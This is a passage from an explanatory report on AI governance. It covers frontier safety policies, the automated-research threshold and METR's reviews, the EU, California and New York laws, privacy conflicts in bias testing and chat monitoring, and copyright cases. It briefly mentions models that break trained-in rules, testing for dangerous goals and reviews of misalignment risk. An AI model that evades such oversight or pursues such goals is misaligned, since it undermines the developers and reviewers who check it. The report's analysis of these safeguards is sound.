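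The biggest change is to Anthropic's promise to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy now states that the company "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own.

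Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is serious, but acting on it removed the clearest obligation in the policy. For known biological weapons, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including filters at least as robust as its original ones. The policy now only recommends the stricter test, a "strong argument" that the company's products will not make catastrophic attacks significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that test but does not guarantee it.

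Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It can pause in other situations but has not promised to.

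The first version of OpenAI's policy graded risks, including persuasion, from low to critical. The 2025 version removed persuasion and dropped the lower grades because the company did not use them in carrying out the policy. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a lower set of thresholds in April 2026 for harm that is "significant but not severe". It may still adjust them as its research develops.

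### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress

Anthropic says it has now crossed one of its thresholds, the one for AI research. It worries that AI could speed up this research so much that other dangers would arrive before anyone was ready. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of progress.

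For acceleration to count as dramatic, Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the previous rate of progress, or two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, so doubling the rate would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. Automated research must also plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

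In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold increase instead of an 81-fold one.

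In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". In May, METR (2026) had also found that the previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

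On the same day in November, METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication altogether, though Anthropic removed nothing.

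Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public, had written in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

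Because the policy uses the word "expect", Anthropic can accept that it has crossed the threshold without accepting that it had done so in July, when the August report's assessment applied. A threshold based on expected acceleration is also more cautious, since a company that had to wait for proof might have too little time to respond.

The main resulting duty is outside review. When a risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold and has significant redactions, Anthropic must give at least one independent reviewer an almost unredacted version to comment on publicly. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company will ask for comments within 30 days. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. Under the policy, Anthropic also plans to log AI development more thoroughly, do new security research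 and test its models for dangerous goals.

Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself require Anthropic to stop or slow down. Even the duty of review may not apply, because the policy attaches it to a model that has crossed the threshold, and the November statement was based on models that did not exist yet. Anthropic could avoid the doubt by having its entire next report reviewed.

Anthropic revised the threshold's definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it clarified that steady overall progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize". TheZvi expects companies to modify thresholds whenever crossing them seems harmless. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a revision corrects a bad definition or just suits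 the company.

### What has become law

Three sets of rules now turn parts of this practice into legal duties.

| | EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Companies that sign it and make models with systemic risk | Developers of the largest models, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Large developers of such models |
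| Applies from | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who enforces it | European Commission, under the AI Act | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can an injured person enforce it? | No | No | No |

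Signing the EU's code is voluntary, but it is one way for a company to show that it meets the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance by other means. Signatories must write a safety framework, define measurable levels of risk, decide before release whether the risk is acceptable, and not go ahead if it isn't. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, within ten days if a death is involved.

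Every signatory to the code must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore can't drop manipulation from the framework it writes under the code, as OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own safety framework. Each signatory still proposes which risks are acceptable, but the Commission can challenge its proposal.

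SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a promise that was once voluntary can lead to a fine. But the law doesn't set a level of safety the framework must achieve, and a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

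A company's best-known safety policy may not be the legally enforceable one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, is its official framework for both California's SB 53 and the EU code. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the company's own policy, so violating it alone probably would not violate SB 53. Anthropic also handles the Californian definitions in a separate document.

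The legal framework covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Following California's definition, OpenAI includes any material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would meet that threshold but not the "thousands" in the *Preparedness Framework*.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have to publish their safety practices and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The changes removed that rule, under which the state, and eventually a court, would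 have decided how much risk was too much.

None of the three gives the family of someone killed in an attack a claim for damages. The family would have to sue under ordinary liability law and prove that the developer's failure contributed to the death, even though the attacker made the weapon. A published framework might help as evidence of what the developer knew it ought to do. SB 53 lets some employees sue, but only over retaliation for reporting dangers.

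### Where companies use fixed prohibitions

AI companies treat some limits as fixed rather than weighing them against other considerations. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI" reorganised it so that models serve what people value but stay within firm boundaries that the company sets. The September 2025 version already prohibited models from ever helping to create biological weapons. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a similar list of "hard constraints" that no instruction can override.

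A fixed rule suits a model because the model has to answer requests one at a time. It can refuse to help design a weapon without estimating how many people would die. The company still needs a risk assessment, because models sometimes break the rules that developers train them to follow. In the earlier example, the rule against helping was absolute, but the filter still let 1% of requests through.

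OpenAI also replaced its threshold for persuasion with a prohibition. The *Preparedness Framework* explains that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that the company would instead rely on measures such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. Users can follow that ban without knowing how persuasive the model is.

Rules on impersonation come closest to the rights-based approach. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using someone's likeness, including a realistic voice, without consent in ways that could mislead others about its authenticity. Google's generative AI policy forbids impersonating a person to deceive, unless the user discloses the impersonation. A fan who posts a clearly labelled song in a singer's cloned voice without the singer's consent may break neither rule.

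These rules bind the user through an agreement with the company. If he breaks them, the company can close his account. The singer can report him, but she isn't a party to the agreement and normally can't sue to enforce it, so she has to rely on the likeness laws to get a court order or damages.

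## What happens when protecting rights and reducing risk conflict?

Measures that reduce risk can intrude on people's rights. A company that forbids users from planning violence with its chatbot can enforce the rule only by examining what they write. A developer that wants to know whether its recruitment system discriminates by ethnicity has to learn the ethnicity of some applicants. Checking that an image generator cannot produce child abuse images may mean trying to produce them, which can be a crime.

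### Testing for discrimination with sensitive data

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias and correct it, while Article 9 of the GDPR forbids them to process data on ethnicity or health unless an exception applies. Without such data, developers can miss serious discrimination.

Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply for jobs, 900 from an ethnic majority and 100 from a minority. The table shows how many of them two screening systems would each wrongly reject.

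| Qualified applicants rejected | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90 of 900 (10%) | 108 of 900 (12%) |
| Minority | 30 of 100 (30%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Everyone | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |

A developer that doesn't know anyone's ethnicity sees only the bottom row, where the systems look the same. Yet System A rejects qualified minority applicants at three times the majority's rate, a gap too large to plausibly be chance. Removing ethnicity from the applications would not close the gap, because a system can use details that correlate with ethnicity, such as a postcode or a second language.

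The test protects minority applicants' right not to be discriminated against, but it can also threaten people's right to privacy, because the company must hold a record of their ethnicity that could leak or be used for another purpose.

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act addressed this conflict by letting developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Its replacement, Article 4a, allows this only under the conditions described earlier, including that no adequate substitute exists, that the developer does not share the data, and that it deletes them afterwards. According to the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke, the developer must also use technical measures to limit reuse of the data, control and document who has access to them, and record why it strictly needed them.

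If a developer could find the gap by submitting invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, it would have to do that instead. But invented CVs may miss the problem if the system penalises something real minority applicants write that the developer did not think to include.

The main change in 2026 was to extend the exception to deployers of high-risk systems, and to developers and deployers of any other AI system or model, if the bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The maker of a dictation app, for example, could record which of its testers have a speech impairment and check whether the software misunderstands them more often. But the extension "does not create any obligation" to look for bias, so a company that never checks does not break Article 4a.

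In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that such processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary", but the scope is far wider than in the original Act.

The ban on sharing the sensitive data makes it unclear whether an independent auditor may examine it, or whether an employer that holds applicants' ethnicity data may pass it to the developer of its screening system. The duty to delete the data is also hard to reconcile with managing risk throughout a system's life. If the developer releases a new version a year later, it may have to collect the data again to check that the bias hasn't returned.

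### Watching conversations for signs of violence

One safeguard against weapons work is to close the accounts of users who keep making dangerous requests. A filter can block individual requests without storing them, but a company that closes accounts after ten dangerous requests has to keep a record of what each user asked. Much of the safety benefit therefore depends on storing conversations and linking them to a person.

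Users have good reasons to object to companies monitoring their conversations, since people tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and violent fantasies they will never act on. In the EU, a company needs a legal basis under the GDPR for this monitoring. The basis for protecting someone's life could cover calling the police in an emergency, but scanning everyone's conversations would probably have to pass the legitimate-interests test.

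Under OpenAI's published rule, automated systems flag possible threats to other people, staff review them, and the company may contact the police if reviewers find "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In August 2025 OpenAI said that it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It normally erased chats within 30 days after a user deleted them, but could keep them longer for legal or security reasons. Anthropic's 2025 rules allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and its filters' scores for up to seven. The conversations a company keeps longest are therefore the ones its filters flag, including those flagged by mistake.

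OpenAI's rule came under public scrutiny after an 18-year-old killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged possible violent intentions, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). It considered telling the police but decided that the case did not meet its threshold. About a dozen employees had reviewed the conversations, and some wanted to alert the police, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a commentary by a law firm critical of the company. OpenAI replied that referring users too often could distress young people when officers arrive unannounced.

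O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the account. The company had since loosened its criteria, because a person may be about to commit violence without telling a chatbot the target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria.

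This shows how much depended on a rule that OpenAI had written and could change by itself, though it doesn't prove that the company broke that rule in June 2025. Closing the account was also a weak safeguard, because OpenAI's system for detecting repeat offenders missed the attacker's second account, which the company found only after the attacker's name became public.

Loosening the criteria for reporting users to the police can expose many more harmless people to police visits, because very few users plan an attack. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users plan one in a year, and an automated system flags 90 of them along with 0.1% of everybody else. Reviewers then have about 100,000 accounts to read, of which about one in 1,100 belongs to an attacker. If they refer 80% of the flagged attackers and 1% of the flagged harmless users, the police hear about 72 attackers and 1,000 harmless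 people. Under a looser standard, reviewers might refer 95% of the flagged attackers and 5% of the harmless users, which would add 13 or 14 attackers and about 4,000 harmless people. That may be worth it, since each attacker might kill several people, but the 4,000 would have a legitimate complaint about police officers coming to their door.

OpenAI has not said how likely violence must be before it contacts the police. O'Leary promised to keep reviewing how the company assesses risk, to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to work on transparency about referrals.

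Courts may decide whether a company in this position has a duty to warn. The New York Times (2026) reported in September that survivors had filed 30 new lawsuits against OpenAI, adding to seven filed by victims' families in April. The plaintiffs contend that OpenAI should have notified the police when it closed the account. If they win, AI companies will have a strong financial reason to report more users to the police. A harmless user who is reported may find it much harder to sue, because she may never learn which message brought the police to her home.

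### Testing for child abuse images

In the United Kingdom, it is a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones. The law makes no general exception for a developer who produces one to test a safeguard. Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies are therefore "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test what their models can do. A developer can remove known abuse images from its training data and test its filters on lawful material, but neither step directly shows whether the filters block abuse images.

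On 12 November 2025 the UK government announced that it would let authorised organisations, such as AI developers and child protection charities, carry out these tests. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) cites figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds child abuse material and has it taken down. Between January and October, the foundation acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. One report can cover many files, and the total number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but the number in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086.

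Testing also raises a rights-based objection. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, many AI-generated images depict real children, and the foundation found a webpage linking to models that imitated 128 named victims. A test image that resembled one of those victims would arguably wrong her even if only the tester saw it, and she has not agreed to it. The government responded by allowing testing only by people it has approved and under conditions it can enforce.

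Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. The defence can cover testing whether someone built or adapted a tool to make prohibited material, and whether a general tool could produce it. The list covers child abuse images, extreme pornography, intimate images of adults made without consent, and manuals for abusers. The regulations can set conditions for testers, charge them fees and make it an offence to break the conditions. The government also planned a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and to protect researchers' wellbeing.

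Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects a tester only once the government has made regulations and authorised that tester. Before making the regulations, the government must consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their powers and win Parliament's approval, as the minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The government does not appear to have made the regulations yet, so a developer that produced an illegal image in a test today could still face prosecution.

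The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool built or adapted to produce child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. This was not yet in force in August. The government says the offence targets offenders who adapt models for this purpose, not AI developers. The testing defence could also cover researchers who need to possess such a tool to study it.

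The regulations will have to settle how much illegal material a test may produce. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. To measure the failure rate to within about a fifth of its true value, the tester would need to produce around 100 illegal images. Making testers stop at the first failure would minimize the number of images, but the developer would learn only that its safeguard can fail, not how often.

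The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the reform but wants testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Section 111 only permits testing. A British defence does not protect a tester from prosecution in other countries. Under the EU's ban on tools that make abuse images, testers must rely on any defence in their national law, so a company with laboratories in London and Paris could not assume the same test was lawful in both.

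### Deciding which comes first

One way to resolve such conflicts is to treat rights as fixed limits, as Nozick did, and to reduce risk only in ways that respect them. The best argument for this is that people can use estimates of risk to justify almost anything. If a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people counts as ten deaths, a company could use that figure to defend reading the messages of 100 million users. Fixed limits prevent such estimates from overriding people's rights, and developers can know in advance where the limits lie.

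Respecting one person's right can harm someone else's. A developer that refuses to record ethnicity protects applicants' privacy but lets System A keep rejecting 20 more of every 100 qualified minority applicants than it would at the majority's rejection rate. Supporters of fixed limits can reply that a company that cannot test its system lawfully should not sell it. That reply is fairly strong for recruitment, because employers can read the applications themselves, but much weaker for image generators that abusers have already downloaded, because nobody can recall them.

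Fixed limits also tend to require further judgements in borderline cases. Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, finalised rules in November 2026 that require large platforms to search for child abuse images, but only in what users share publicly. According to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026), Ofcom's guidance still lets platforms judge encrypted groups by their profile pictures, descriptions or coded terms, a practice the regulator admits "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". If lawmakers drew the same line between public and private content for chatbots, companies could monitor very few conversations.

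Another approach is to weigh the right against the risk in each case. The AI Act does this for police use of live facial recognition in public places. The police must weigh how serious, probable and widespread the harm would be without it against the consequences of using it for everyone's rights. In an emergency they can start before a judge or an independent authority has approved the use, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. The argument for weighing is that the facts of each case matter, since a search for a kidnapped child may justify an intrusion that a search for a pickpocket does not.

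The main objection to weighing rights against risk is that the result depends on who does it and what they can see. OpenAI's staff disagreed about the same conversations, the company made the final decision, and the user had no chance to reply. Requiring independent approval for referrals would hold companies to rules closer to those for the police. In the example above, a panel could perhaps consider 1,072 proposed referrals a year, though not the 100,000 accounts that the automated system flags. But company staff would already have read the conversations before a referral reached the panel.

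Lawmakers can also write a narrow exception with safeguards, as they did in Article 4a and section 111. This keeps the general rule in place, and elected representatives rather than companies decide when to depart from it. Developers can read the conditions beforehand, and regulators can check whether developers have met them.

Such exceptions take time to put in place, however, and they cover only what lawmakers foresaw. More than a year after the British announcement, testers still appear to have no defence they can use. Exceptions also tend to grow. The bias-testing exception covered only developers of high-risk systems when the AI Act became law in 2024, but two years later it covered developers and deployers of every kind of AI system. The British government can likewise change the list of offences in section 112 by regulations, without a new Act.

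An exception works best when lawmakers can describe the permitted act in advance, such as recording ethnicity for a bias test or producing an illegal image in an approved laboratory. Lawmakers could also specify who may read users' conversations, how long a company may keep them and who must approve a referral. But they could not define in advance which messages from an 18-year-old mean that a shooting is coming, so somebody would still have to judge each case.

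## How clear have these obligations proved in practice?

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which fix what the law requires in advance, and standards, which leave a court to decide afterwards whether someone's conduct was reasonable. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared how much work rules and standards create. A rule takes more work to write, because lawmakers have to work out the right answer in advance. A standard leaves that work to the people who must guess what a court will decide, and later to the court. A rule therefore usually takes less work overall when conduct happens often, since lawmakers do the work once for everybody, while a standard usually takes less when conduct is rare or varies a lot.

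Suppose each developer of a recruitment system pays a lawyer €20,000 for an opinion on what "sufficiently representative" data are. A regulator could instead spend €2 million working out how many test applications a system needs, and each developer would then pay €1,000 for advice on applying that rule. With 20 developers, leaving the standard undefined costs €400,000 in total, while the rule costs about €2 million. The rule is cheaper if there are more than about 105 developers.

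Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as separate from whether the law is a rule or a standard. A rule can be crude or elaborate, and courts can build up fine distinctions under a standard.

Rights-based and risk-based laws can both use either rules or standards. The GDPR protects a right through a standard, the legitimate-interests test. The Delaney Clause on food additives and the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations are rules that address risk.

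### Sorting real systems into tiers

The AI Act's tiers are meant to work like rules. In an early test, the German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in industry, tried to classify 106 business systems under the drafts of the Act then being negotiated. Its *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) rated 19 systems high-risk (18%), 44 low-risk (42%) and one possibly prohibited. The other 42 (40%) were unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

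The difficulty of classifying systems varied by department. Nine of the ten human resources systems were clearly high-risk, and 13 of the 14 marketing and sales systems were clearly low-risk. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear. Many of the doubts were about what a single term covers, such as whether software that predicts when a machine will break down is a "safety component" of that machine.

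The 40% figure is a poor guide to the law today. The study tested drafts of the Act, and the final version added the Article 6(3) exemption. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* also acknowledges that some systems were unclear only because their descriptions lacked detail. Lawyers still cite the figure, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses it as evidence that the current categories are hard to apply. The paper's own examples are more useful. An AI agent that trains a company's staff might or might not count as part of a "vocational training institution", and one that analyses leases might become high-risk once a dispute over a lease reaches court.

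A much larger study followed in 2026. For appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the researchers had a language model collect 2,451 uses of AI from the websites of 628 German start-ups. Five language models voted on the tier of each use, and two people then checked the result. They could not classify 69 companies, or 11%. The other 559 divided as follows, counting each company by its riskiest use:

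| Tier | Start-ups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Transparency duties | 147 | 26.3% |
| Low-risk | 270 | 48.3% |
| Prohibited | 0 | 0% |

The institute contrasts its 25.4% figure with the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. However, the Commission counted applications, while the institute counted start-ups, which had nearly four uses each on average. If each use had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, about 25% of companies with four uses would have at least one high-risk use (1 − 0.93⁴). The institute's result is therefore compatible with the Commission's estimate. The institute also ignored the Article 6(3) exemption, which probably makes its figure too high.

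The two studies used different samples and methods, so the fall in unclear cases from 40% to 11% does not show that the law became clearer. In the 2026 study, the people checking the labels could see the models' answers first, which may have influenced them. They overruled the models for 58 companies, and in 49 of those cases the models had rated a low-risk company as high-risk.

Some systems are hard to classify under the Act. Software that plans staff shifts from expected customer numbers may be low-risk, but it could easily become high-risk if a single update added employees' characteristics to its inputs.

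Both studies relied on specialists reading short descriptions. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) instead built an online questionnaire from the final text of the Act and had people use it to classify AI systems. All 78 participants worked for one company with more than 100,000 employees. The researchers observed the first 11 as each classified a system from their own work. The other 67 used the questionnaire on their own.

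Twenty-one of those 67 agreed that they had found particular questions difficult. Nine mentioned the same one: whether any of some 20 EU product laws covers the system and requires an outside body to check it. Answering it requires detailed knowledge of those laws. The term "safety component" caused trouble again, partly because the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation define it differently. In the observed group, several people classified their system wrongly because they misread the question about prohibited practices and considered how somebody might misuse the system rather than what it was for.

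Participants rated the chance to consult an expert highly, but only six of the 67 clicked to see an expert's contact details. The results cover the experience of using the tool, not the share of people who reached the right tier. Borderline cases do not yet have a right answer to compare with, because no court has ruled on them.

Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the EU's medical device rules also sort products into classes, but with less uncertainty, perhaps because they build on decades of practice. If so, part of the problem may disappear as regulators and courts decide cases. The European Commission's draft guidelines, published after the researchers collected their data, already answer many of the questions about recruitment.

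### What the amendments left open

Developers that know their system's risk tier also need to know what that tier requires. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the 2026 amendments postponed the deadlines without fixing the problems with the duties, which "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". The technical standards were still unfinished in September. They are meant to cover fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that works in one may be of little use in another. Too few outside assessors are qualified to check a product under several EU laws at once.

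Raposo makes an exception for the ban on sexual images made without consent, which she considers a good rule that closed a gap. Her criticism of the 10^25 threshold is less convincing. She writes that only a few leading developers can confidently assess whether a model crosses it, but most other developers don't need a precise estimate. A company with 100 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need more than three years of continuous training to reach the threshold. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for a company that modifies another developer's model without knowing how much computing went into it.

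In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli disputes how much the missing standards matter. They are voluntary, and a developer can show compliance in other ways. The law does need national authorities to enforce it, and she considers their lateness the bigger cause of delay. Without the standards, though, the recruitment company has to pay to work out for itself how to show compliance, which is the more expensive option in Kaplow's comparison.

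*High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Commission's draft guidance covers only classification, with guidance on the duties themselves to follow. The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so no fine or court case has tested them yet.

### Mistaken copyright takedowns

Permission rules have a longer record. Under US copyright law, a website that promptly removes material after a valid complaint is generally protected from damages, and the NO FAKES Act would extend a similar procedure to likenesses. Websites can easily follow this procedure, but it is much harder to know whether a complaint was right.

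Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield published the best-known study of errors, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, in 2016. They examined by hand a random sample of 1,826 removal requests, drawn from 108 million made over six months, most of which automated systems had sent to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of the sample, the material plainly did not match the work the complainant claimed to own, which would mean about 4.5 million mistakes across all the requests. Around 28% of the sample were of questionable validity, for example because the use might have been lawful.

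Complaints by individuals may be a better guide to likeness claims, since singers and private citizens will make many of those claims. Urban and her co-authors also studied requests to Google's image search, which came mostly from individuals and small businesses, and found about 70% of them questionable. One person had sent more than half of the requests, but more than a third of the rest were also questionable.

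In the first half of 2021, YouTube's automated matching system, Content ID, made more than 722 million copyright claims. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them, but about 60% of those disputes ended in the uploader's favour, which means some 2.2 million claims failed. That is a minimum for the number of wrong claims, because uploaders who don't understand the procedure or fear a lawsuit may not dispute them.

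These figures are old, and they come from copyright, where software can compare a file with an original. A complaint about a cloned voice is harder to judge because someone must decide whether listeners would recognise the singer and whether the song is satire. Error rates for likeness complaints could well be higher, but there is not yet enough experience to measure them.

### Permission to train on copyrighted work

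A developer that copies a book to train a model needs the copyright owner's permission unless an exception applies. In the United States the main exception is fair use, which courts decide by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the developer took, and the effect on the market for the original.

District judges gave quite different accounts of it in 2025. In February, a judge in Delaware held that the start-up Ross Intelligence had not made fair use of legal summaries owned by Thomson Reuters when it trained a competing research tool. Ross appealed. In June, two judges of the same court in California ruled within two days of each other:

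- William Alsup held that training Anthropic's Claude on books was fair use and "exceedingly transformative". He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce rival books.
- Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the authors suing it had brought too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

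Under these two rulings, training may be lawful, but the outcome could depend on how well the authors' lawyers prepare. Neither ruling binds other judges.

Alsup was much firmer about Anthropic's pirated books. The company had downloaded more than 7 million copies from pirate libraries and kept them permanently, and he held that this was not fair use, whatever it later did with them. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,100 for each of roughly 480,000 works. American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so a jury could in theory have awarded from about $360 million to $72 billion.

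The settlement therefore concerned the clearest part of the law, the obligation not to take a pirated copy of a book that shops sell. It left the harder question about training to other cases. It covered only works that met conditions such as timely registration with the US Copyright Office, so many authors received nothing even though Anthropic had copied their books from the pirate libraries too.

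EU law looks more exact. Developers may copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has opted out, and for online works the opt-out must be machine-readable. German courts have disagreed about what counts as machine-readable. In 2024 a Hamburg court suggested that a sentence in ordinary English might be enough, since AI can read it, but in December 2025 the city's appeal court took a stricter view. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the data-mining exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and could repeat.

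### Scoring the companies' promises

Companies write their own safety policies, so an outsider can ask whether a promise is specific and whether the company has kept it. Most published ratings are based mainly on how the policies are worded.

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It gives a reason for each of its 780 judgements. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. Hardly any had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or stated exactly which abilities would make them pause development. The scores reflect how little the policies commit the companies to in advance, though the comparison is arguably harsh, because airlines, unlike AI developers, have decades of accident records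 from which to calculate risk.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a wider scope. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. According to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, seven independent experts graded nine companies for the July edition, using 37 indicators in six areas.

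| Company | Score (A = 4.0) | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |

For safety frameworks alone, the grades ranged from B− for Anthropic to F for two companies. No company scored above D+ on what the institute calls existential safety. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

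The grades are a weak measure of clarity. A company that made only a few modest promises in exact terms would probably get a low grade, even though anyone could check whether it had kept them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs. Rankings can also change quickly. In the July edition, xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth, which may reflect changes in what the companies disclosed as much as in what they did.

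Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little above half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. The researchers used only public evidence, so a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero. Access like METR's at Anthropic could provide the missing evidence, but so far it covers few companies and few commitments.

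### What a mistake costs

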